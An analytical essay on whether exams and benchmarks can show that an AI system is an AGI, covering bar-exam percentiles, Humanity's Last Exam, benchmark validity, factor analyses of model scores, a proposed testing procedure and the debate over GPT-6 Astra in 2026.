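GPT-4 scored twice as high on the harder mathematics contest as on the easier one, the AMC 10. Its 30 points on the AMC 10 are what random guessing would give on average, and a blank paper would have scored 37.5, because the contest awards points for unanswered questions. Some of the difference between the two contests may be luck, as each has only 25 questions. But a person with the same SAT result as GPT-4 would probably have done well on the AMC 10.

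GPT-4's bar exam result attracted the most attention, but the reported percentile was misleading. Eric Martínez showed in 2024 that the 90th-percentile figure came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. He re-estimated the percentile against other groups of test-takers.

| People compared with GPT-4 | Whole exam | Essays only |
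|---|---|---|
| Candidates in a recent July | Below 69th percentile | About 48th |
| Candidates taking the exam for the first time | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's answers were the same in every row, and only the comparison group changed. Compared with new lawyers, GPT-4 scored roughly average overall and poorly on the essays, which resemble legal work more than the multiple-choice questions do.

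Models have improved a lot since then. According to the healthcare editorial, GPT-4 scored 51.2% on Japanese questions that kidney specialists use to renew their certificates, where the pass mark is 60%, and OpenAI's later o1 pro scored 81.3%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Written exams for people now do little to distinguish the leading models, and the interesting question is what a pass shows about a model's abilities.

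### Bar questions and a lawyer's work

Narayanan and Kapoor objected in 2023 that professional exams overemphasise what language models are good at. "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day," they wrote (quoted in Roig). A lawyer also has to find out what the client wants, notice which facts are missing, negotiate and keep track of a case for months.

Answering bar questions isn't a human lawyer's job either, and American states still use the exam to decide who may practise, but they rarely use it alone. Nearly all states normally require a law degree, and they also check the candidate's character. The exam is a last check on someone the examiners already know a good deal about, and a machine that passes it has met only that last requirement.

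Reynolds traces how people get from a score to a decision. A model does well on a set of tests, and someone takes this as evidence of general reasoning. A company then builds a product on the model and authorises its use, expecting it to do professional work and lawyers to catch the remaining mistakes. The argument covers the model's answers, the product's output, the work after review and the consequences for clients, but the score measures only the model's answers.

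Even if there is good evidence for each step, the steps have to fit together. One study might show that a model can answer questions about legal texts it is given. Another might show that lawyers catch most errors in memos from a tool that searches for its own sources. Both concern "legal work", but the second study involves a different task from the one the model was tested on, so together they don't show that the model's memos are safe to use.

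Reynolds cites legal-research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations, or invented information, because the tools looked up real documents. A preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. At that rate, a lawyer who made ten independent queries would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucination.

This evidence counts against inferring professional competence from an exam, but it does not show that the exam is uninformative. A model that failed the bar exam because it didn't know the law would presumably be a worse legal assistant than one that passed. Narayanan and Kapoor question how much a pass proves, and to establish AGI it would have to prove competence far beyond law.

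### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 experts, takes this kind of test about as far as it can go. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wanted a harder successor to MMLU, on which leading models were already scoring over 90%. Before any person reviewed a proposed question, they tried it on several of the best models of the day and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question passed only if the models did worse on average than random guessing.

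Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped refine the questions and chose the best. To attract good questions, the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 and $500 for each of the next 500.

This filter made the first scores low by design, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% and GPT-4o 2.7%. Since 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, random guessing on those alone could give up to 4.8%. GPT-4o scored below that because the organisers had kept questions that mislead models. Its score is therefore a poor measure of how far it was from an expert's level.

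The filter also selects for rare expertise. Suppose that an ornithologist submits 20 questions from her final-year exam. The models were trained on the standard textbooks, so they answer 19 correctly, and the filter keeps only the one about an obscure bone in the hummingbird's tail. Most ornithologists would probably miss that one too. The organisers also required short answers that a computer could check, and they wanted graduate-level or highly specialised content. This rules out most things that everyone can do but models cannot, such as remembering last week's conversation. The exam would therefore be flawed as a test of AGI, because hardly any person could pass it and it covers a narrow kind of ability.

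Scores rose quickly anyway. The best result on the text-only part, which has 2,158 questions according to *ReThinker* (2026), is now about 61%. o1's 8% is not directly comparable because it includes questions with images, but that difference explains little of the rise. A model with 61% on the text-only part would get about 53% on the full set even if it missed every image question. In September 2026 the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 80.2%.

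Errors in the answer key make high scores on the original version harder to interpret. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions were probably wrong. The organisers partly confirmed this and set up a process for correcting the exam. If the estimate is right, a candidate who always gave the true answer could score only about 70% on those questions, so a much higher score would be a reason to suspect memorisation.

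Phan and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were in each answer. A well-calibrated candidate is right on about half of the questions where she claims 50% confidence. The first models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and their calibration errors were all above 70%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that the exam gives no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the main score. A doctor who guessed whenever she was unsure would be dangerous even if she knew more than her colleagues.

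The organisers think a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently or that it is AGI. Branford and Kraft doubt even the first claim, partly because companies profit from making models look human-like. That is a fair warning about advertising, but the organisers stated these limits in January 2025, when every model was failing the exam.

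### How well benchmark designers support their claims

*Humanity's Last Exam* states its limits more openly than most benchmark papers do. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how papers on other language-model benchmarks justify their claims about what the benchmarks measure. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for keywords, which left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

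About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 32% compared the results with a human baseline. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing scores, which means many of the rankings could be partly due to luck. The questions in 38% of the benchmarks came from human exams or other existing sources.

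Bean and colleagues use the AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, to show how a reused exam can mislead. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. For a pupil this hardly matters, because anyone who can do the problem could also do it with less convenient numbers and a calculator. Language models have had trouble with arithmetic on large numbers, so a good AIME score would not show that they could solve the same problem with realistic figures. The contest's writers had no reason to test for this weakness because their candidates didn't have it.

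Branford and Kraft conclude from the review that many benchmarks are "largely useless". This goes too far, because a test can measure what it claims to measure even if its designers never showed that it does. The review also depends on judgement, and two experts rating the same paper agreed only moderately. But the review does show that designers often have not done the work needed to justify treating a benchmark score as evidence of general ability.

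### Whether one factor explains machines' scores

If machines' scores on different tests are also correlated, that would be evidence that a high score reflects something general. Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Developers don't test every model on every benchmark, so 58% of the possible scores were missing. For his main analysis he used the 19 models that had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, two mathematics tests, a programming test and a set of graduate-level science questions.

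Krakauer puts the models' test scores on a common scale, calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, and finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. He calls this factor *G*, by analogy with Spearman's *g*. In a large sample, *G* would explain only 20% of the variation if the five tests were uncorrelated, and 100% if they were perfectly correlated.

| Models | Number of models | Number of tests | Variation that *G* explains |
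|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, with the trend over time removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The first figure is inflated because newer models are better at everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary would correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen because both grow with age. Krakauer therefore predicts each score from the model's release date and analyses the remaining variation. *G* still explains 77% of it, more than *g* explains in people.

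He interprets the lower rows as a fall in generality. In his account, all the companies at first relied on larger models and more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later they specialised, for example in models that reason at length before answering, and strength in one area predicted strength in another less well.

The evidence for the fall is weak, and Krakauer himself calls conclusions from such a small sample provisional. The 64% comes from four models, and random scores for four models on four unrelated tests would typically give about 60%. The drop from 92% to 77% is better supported, but it compares two groups of seven models. The correlations could also have weakened without any specialisation, because when most models get nearly everything right on a test, the remaining differences between them are largely noise.

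Krakauer also shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times to see how large a factor could arise by chance. In every group big enough to check, the main factor was larger than chance would produce, but a second factor, which would indicate specialisation, was not. His data are therefore stronger evidence that a general factor exists than that it is disappearing.

Other research supports the general factor. Krakauer describes a study by Ilić and Gignac, who analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that one factor explained about 66% of the variation in scores. Epoch AI found that benchmark scores correlate well across subjects, and that a single dimension of general capability captures much of the variation between models. A second dimension, which it called "Claudiness", separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest because they were relatively good at carrying out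 tasks on a computer and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

The correlations between models' scores on different tests are the best evidence that exam scores mean something beyond the exam. If contamination or training on a format fully explained the scores, we would not expect a model that did well on one test to do well on a different one. But the correlations could also arise because a company that trains hard for one famous test probably trains for the others too. Ilić and Gignac think the factor common to the tests reflects achievement, or acquired knowledge, and they found little evidence of the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

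Roig's results are a reason not to rely on the correlations for practical work. His company, Kamiwaza AI, gave 35 model configurations a set of office tasks, such as finding figures in a database or searching files, and changed the details each time to prevent memorisation. He reports that rankings on traditional benchmarks predicted the results poorly, and that newer models in the Llama and Qwen families did not always beat older ones. Kamiwaza has an interest in promoting its own benchmark, and most of the models were small by the standards of the leading companies. But the tasks resemble office work more closely than an exam does.

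Even a perfect correlation between machines' scores on different tests would not show that the machines are general. If chess engines of very different strengths were tested on openings, endgames and fast games, the stronger engines would do better on all three. One factor would then explain nearly all the variation in scores, though every engine could still only play chess. The correlations show whether a model that beats others on one test will also beat them on another, but not whether it has an ability that none of the tests covers, such as storing new memories. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on that ability in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues.

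Comparing machines' scores with people's also requires what psychologists call measurement invariance: a given score must indicate the same ability in both groups. These invented scores show what can happen without it.

| Candidate | Exam score | Quality of work |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker graduate | 60 | 55 |
| Stronger graduate | 90 | 85 |
| Older model | 60 | 10 |
| Newer model | 90 | 40 |

The exam predicts the quality of work equally well for the models and the graduates, since 30 more points on the exam go with 30 more points at work. A customer could therefore safely choose the better model by exam score. But the newer model matches the stronger graduate on the exam and does worse at work than the weaker graduate. Exam scores alone don't show this gap, so someone has to measure the work as well. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world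 tasks.

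## How to choose a test, worked through on GPT-6 Astra

How much real work an examiner has to measure depends on how people will use the result. A forecaster, a lawyer drafting a contract, an official who has to warn the public and someone deciding what to call a system may all ask for "a test of AGI", but they need different tests.

### What the answer is for

A name should tell people roughly what to expect. A typical-human standard suits choosing a name because it comes closest to what people usually mean by AGI. False positives and false negatives are about equally bad here, since both mislead the listener.

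Forecasters can use an arbitrary bar if it stays fixed and independent observers can agree on whether a machine has cleared it. For example, Metaculus uses the 75th percentile on the SAT, an arbitrary mark that people can look up.

A warning has to come early, so missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The warning should also be about the ability that would do the damage. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra is the first model to reach the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI didn't have to decide whether Astra was an AGI to conclude this, and a narrow hacking program with the same ability would deserve the same warning.

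A contract needs a bar that two parties with opposite interests can't dispute. The partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft shows how hard this is to set. According to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), their agreement meant that Microsoft would not benefit from any AGI that OpenAI built. Leaked documents showed that ChatGPT had to generate $100 billion in profits before OpenAI could declare AGI. Profit is an absurd measure of intelligence, because a narrow drug-discovery program might earn that much and a generally intelligent machine might never make money. It makes more sense as a contract term because accountants can check it, although Fletcher and Khan point out that it is unclear which profits the AGI itself would have to generate.

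The October 2025 version required independent experts to verify a declaration. Fletcher and Khan warn that a threshold like this can reward the companies for delay and for vagueness about what their systems can do.

The clause seems to have disappeared within a year. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September 2026, the interviewer says he thinks AGI is finally out of the Microsoft agreement, and Brockman doesn't correct him. This is weak evidence of what the contract says, and the companies' published terms would be much better.

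### How the bar moves the date

The choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades. The Metaculus figures below come from its list of questions on 26 July 2026. The others come from an April and May survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

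| Definition | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's weak question | About 1,800 Metaculus users | August 2028 |
| Metaculus's strong question | About 1,900 Metaculus users | October 2032 |
| Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Superforecasters | 2047 |
| The same | Invited experts | 2050 |

The Metaculus medians change over time. Another reading from 2026 gave 2027 for the weak question and 2030 for the strong one, also a gap of several years.

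The much longer gap between Metaculus and the institute reflects different forecasters as well as different definitions. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, while the institute chose its panel. The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, an event the panel's median forecast gave an 80% chance. Allowing for the possibility that it doesn't would push the dates later. Legg's forecasts are a cleaner comparison because they come from one person. He puts three to six years between minimal and full AGI.

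All the forecasts in the table predate Astra. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### A procedure

Whatever the purpose, an examiner can avoid most of the mistakes in the tests described so far by taking eight steps.

1. State the claim, including which system it concerns, which harness the system uses and what the answer is for. Otherwise people can credit one system with what another did, or change the claim once the results are in.
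2. Name the reference population. "Human level" can mean the median adult or the best surgeon in the world, and an examiner who leaves this open can easily end up with a best-human standard by accident.
3. Give the test to a sample of those people, with the same instructions, time and tools. This prevents the examiner from guessing what people would score, as happened with the expert benchmark for MMLU. It also exposes a bar that is too high, because most of the sample will fail.
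4. Check that narrow systems fail. A chess engine would fail almost anything, so the examiner should include a program that someone has built specially for the test. If it passes, the content is too narrow, and raising the pass mark may only shut out more people.
5. Use material that neither the system nor its developers have seen. This guards against contamination, and against training on close imitations if the format is new as well.
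6. Cover several kinds of task, including some that last for weeks, and decide beforehand how the scores will combine. An examiner who picks the weights afterwards can often get whichever answer she prefers.
7. Set the required reliability. A demonstration proves only that the system can do something once, perhaps after many failed attempts.
8. Say whether a pass is necessary for AGI, sufficient for it, or only evidence. This stops people from treating a good score as a verdict when the examiner never meant it as one.

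Measuring reliability takes more trials than people might expect. A system that gets a day's work right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting through 20 working days without a mistake. To be 95% confident that a system's success rate is at least 90%, an examiner needs to see 29 successes in a row. To be equally confident of a rate of at least 99%, she needs to see 299. She should base the required rate on what the people in her sample achieve, since they make mistakes too.

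The results from people and narrow systems also help the examiner judge how strongly a pass suggests general intelligence. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a machine is generally intelligent, and that 90% of generally intelligent systems would pass her test. If 30% of systems without general intelligence would also pass, a pass should raise her estimate to 75%. If only 1% would, it should raise her estimate to about 99%. She can't measure these rates directly, but the human pass rate is a rough substitute for the 90%, and her trials of narrow programs give some idea of how often systems without general intelligence would pass.

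All this can be done at a reasonable cost. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session. At that rate, paying 100 adults to take a 40-hour test would cost about $307,000. That is a lot for a university department but very little for a company that trains models on 100,000 chips.

### The parity exam and the SAT criterion

Anthony wrote both tests for forecasters, who mainly need clear terms. As tests of AGI, they do well on some steps and badly on others.

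| Step | Parity exam | SAT mathematics criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Human-machine intelligence parity | One of four signs of a "weakly general" system |
| Reference population | Graduate students at leading universities | SAT takers, at their 75th percentile |
| Same conditions | Mostly, and the marking is blind | Partly, with no stated time limit for the machine |
| Narrow systems fail | Depends on what the interviewers ask | No, a mathematics program could pass |
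| Unseen material | Yes, the interviewers can invent questions | No, the papers date from about 2015 to 2020 |
| Coverage and combination | The interviewers choose the topics, and the machine must beat two of three students | One subject, and the machine must meet the other three criteria too |
| Reliability | One two-hour contest | One section of one paper |
| What a pass means | Sufficient for parity | Necessary for the question, but not sufficient |

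The parity exam is the easier one to repair. Its live questions and blind marking are worth keeping, but the claim is about humans in general, so the examiners should replace the three students with, say, 30 adults chosen at random. They could then require the machine to outscore at least three of the adults, instead of most of them. An adult exactly as able as the other 30 would pass about 90% of the time, whereas someone exactly as able as the three students would fail under the original rule half the time.

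The interviewers should also cover a fixed list of kinds of task, such as planning, learning a new game and remembering instructions from an earlier session. The sessions should run over several weeks. A total score could still hide a complete failure at one kind of task, so each kind needs a minimum mark. Because minimum marks make the exam harder for people too, the examiners could first try it on a separate group of adults and set the marks so that about nine in ten of them reach every minimum.

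The SAT criterion can't test for AGI on its own because it covers only mathematics. A newly written exam would fix the contamination, but lowering the required mark would let more narrow programs pass. Mathematics makes more sense as a small part of a broader test, with some everyday problems such as comparing two phone tariffs, and a good result should count only as evidence. GPT-4 scored well above the SAT mark in 2023, but in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues it got zero for storing new memories.

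### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Axios reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He had been vaguer in the Stratechery interview, recorded before the announcement, where he said that either Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

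Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Both men's commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

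Neither Brockman nor Huang proposed a test. According to The Next Web, Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) says that neither man specified a definition. The phrase is too vague to help much in choosing a test. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

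Brockman came close to a usable criterion when the interviewer asked him about memory. He said the question was whether a system could learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, and that it didn't matter whether it did so by changing its internal connections or by writing notes. An examiner could check this in Astra with the three-week test of whether it remembers a colleague's preferences.

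Huang had accepted a specific test in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. According to Fortune (2026), Fridman had asked whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. R&D World reports that Huang had in mind an agent whose app becomes briefly popular and then fades, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. This test has both faults that critics find in exams, because hardly any adult has built a billion-dollar company, and a narrow program that produced thousands of apps might get lucky with one. According to TechSpot, Huang also called the AGI milestone senseless on an earnings call, shortly before he announced that Astra had reached it.

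In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) set out to explain why the market didn't care, which suggests that investors were unimpressed. Their reaction is weak evidence of what Astra can do, because share prices depend on what investors already expected as well as on a model's abilities.

### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which holds an annual conference on the subject, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It took the position that no test is generally accepted. It also separated Astra's achievements from those of other models. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

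The society's comparison is less strict about evidence from older models. It lists "Prior GPT evidence" for both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Astra would probably do at least as well as GPT-4.5 in a short chat, but that is an inference rather than a test result.

The society also lists scores that OpenAI reported for Astra, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of operating a computer), 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.2% on *Humanity's Last Exam* with tools. There is no way to tell whether the AutomationBench score, which sounds low, is below the human level without scores from office workers on the same tasks.

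The comparison is useful as a list of what to check. It can't settle whether Astra is an AGI, because its tests have different reference populations and the society had not agreed on how to combine the results. According to the comparison, nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

### The dissenters

Gary Marcus replied to Huang's post the same day. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports his complaint that declaring AGI without first defining it confuses the debate. He accepted that Astra showed important advances, for instance in programming, but thought it did not meet conventional definitions of AGI.

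Marcus had his own test, a bet he made in late 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. As Marcus and Brundage describe it, Brundage wins if a panel judges that AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Marcus risks $2,000, so Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Marcus estimated that Astra might manage one or two of the ten tasks.

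The bet does well on the sixth step because the two men agreed in advance on the tasks and on how many were enough. It does worse on the second step because they drew the tasks partly from an essay about matching leading humans, so a machine could fail most of them and still be as capable as a typical adult. The terms also refer to "AI systems" in the plural, which might allow several systems to win the bet together.

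Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, used a much lower bar. He told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but one such gap would not prove much, since plenty of competent adults have odd gaps too.

### What the four views imply for Astra

The verdicts below are judgements based on the public evidence. OpenAI's Charter has its own row because its bar is lower than Hassabis's.

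| View | Is Astra an AGI? | Most important missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people should be able to pass | Not established | Results on a wide range of ordinary tasks, next to a sample of adults |
| AGI should match the best people | No | Top-level work and original discoveries in every field |
| OpenAI's Charter | Not established | A comparison with workers across most kinds of paid work |
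| A test should measure learning | Closest to yes | Learning outside small games, and remembering it later |
| A profile should replace the pass mark | No verdict | A published profile, especially a score for memory |

Under the first view, Astra very likely qualifies for Lenthall-Cleary's lower levels, which allow a system to lack long-term memory. It may also meet Legg's standard for minimal AGI, but nobody has published results for Astra on anything like his thousands of ordinary tasks, or let a team search for its weaknesses for two months. Its scores in advanced mathematics are almost no help in judging whether it would pass.

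The second view is the only one under which Astra is clearly not AGI. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, has been using Astra and told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. This is an expert's impression, not a measurement, but a system that matched the best person in every field would surely have surprised him.

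Astra has its best case under the third view, since in one harness it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize still doesn't call it an AGI, and ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a more basic objection. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would still learn better than they do. Few people would require that much for human-level intelligence, but he is right that Astra's learning looks less efficient when we count its training.

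Somebody has to grade Astra before we can judge it by the fourth view. A score of zero for memory storage would mean that it still has GPT-5's worst weakness, however well it did elsewhere. If Astra earned most of its memory storage points by keeping notes, examiners would have to decide whether notes count, and Brockman thinks they should.

Someone can still reasonably say that Astra is an AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, and that AGI arrived when machines mastered language. By this definition Astra is an AGI, but so were the chatbots of 2023, so AGI did not arrive with Astra's launch in September 2026. Forrester also says that AGI has arrived, at a first stage it calls "competent AGI". Such a system must work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, carry out related tasks over several days, identify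 gaps in its own knowledge, and refine its actions using memory and self-critique. These requirements are demanding, and most exams test none of them, but a system competent in only one domain is not general in the usual sense.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus object to claims of this kind in general, arguing in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Their objection applies well to the use of ARC-AGI-3 as proof, but less well to Agüera y Arcas, whose argument rests on the range of things people can ask a model to do.

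### Newer models

Newer models soon followed Astra. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases in ten days, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, three Gemini 4 models from Google and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on *Humanity's Last Exam* with tools, 17 points more than OpenAI reported for the first Astra. In Anthropic's own table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%. These are the companies' own figures, and none fills the gaps in the table above.

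Ethan Mollick's assessment of Fable 5.2 is more useful because he defines AGI first. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes it as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He notes that this leaves out most jobs, which also involve other people and the physical world. He then gave the model varied challenges. It turned a small keyboard into a games console without public instructions. When he asked it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sellers, based on public agendas from 201 local governments.

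Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His trials show more of the model's range than a single exam would. But he chose the challenges himself and didn't give them to human experts, so the comparison with experts depends on his judgement. The business is also still a plan, and it would take a year to find out whether it earns the money.

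In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians still have to confirm the proof, though it is in a form that a computer can check. If it is correct, an AI has helped prove something that no mathematician had proved alone. That would still not meet Hassabis's standard, which requires a new conjecture as well as a proof. The same post describes AI systems as "remarkably bad" at writing, so excellence in mathematics evidently still doesn't guarantee competence elsewhere.

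### Whether to drop the word

Information Age reports that Sam Altman has called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", although he also said that it was "sort of" here. There is a good case for dropping the term. When researchers began to use it in the early 2000s, every AI system was narrow, so it was useful for referring to something very different. Now the best systems meet some definitions and fail others, so two people can agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

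Naming the capability would be clearer, for example by saying that a system can complete a month-long software project without help. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and has a test for it, which Fletcher and Khan describe. An AI agent does a job without revealing what it is, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. By this measure, transformative AI has arrived once agents can pass the test in half of all jobs, weighted by the money involved.

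Named capabilities are better than "AGI" for warnings and for most contracts, and OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have done without the word. But nobody can make everyone stop using it. Executives announce AGI to the press, thousands of people forecast its arrival, and OpenAI still promises in its Charter to act in particular ways when AGI arrives. Elon Musk has claimed in court filings against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI, so judges may have to consider what the word means. People who hear such claims need a way to question them.

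The alternatives aren't necessarily clearer, either. Altman says that people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", which is at least as hard to test. Testing a named capability still takes most of the eight steps. Mann's test, for example, should specify how long the agent works before the employer decides, because an agent that does well for a week may lose track of a project in its second month.
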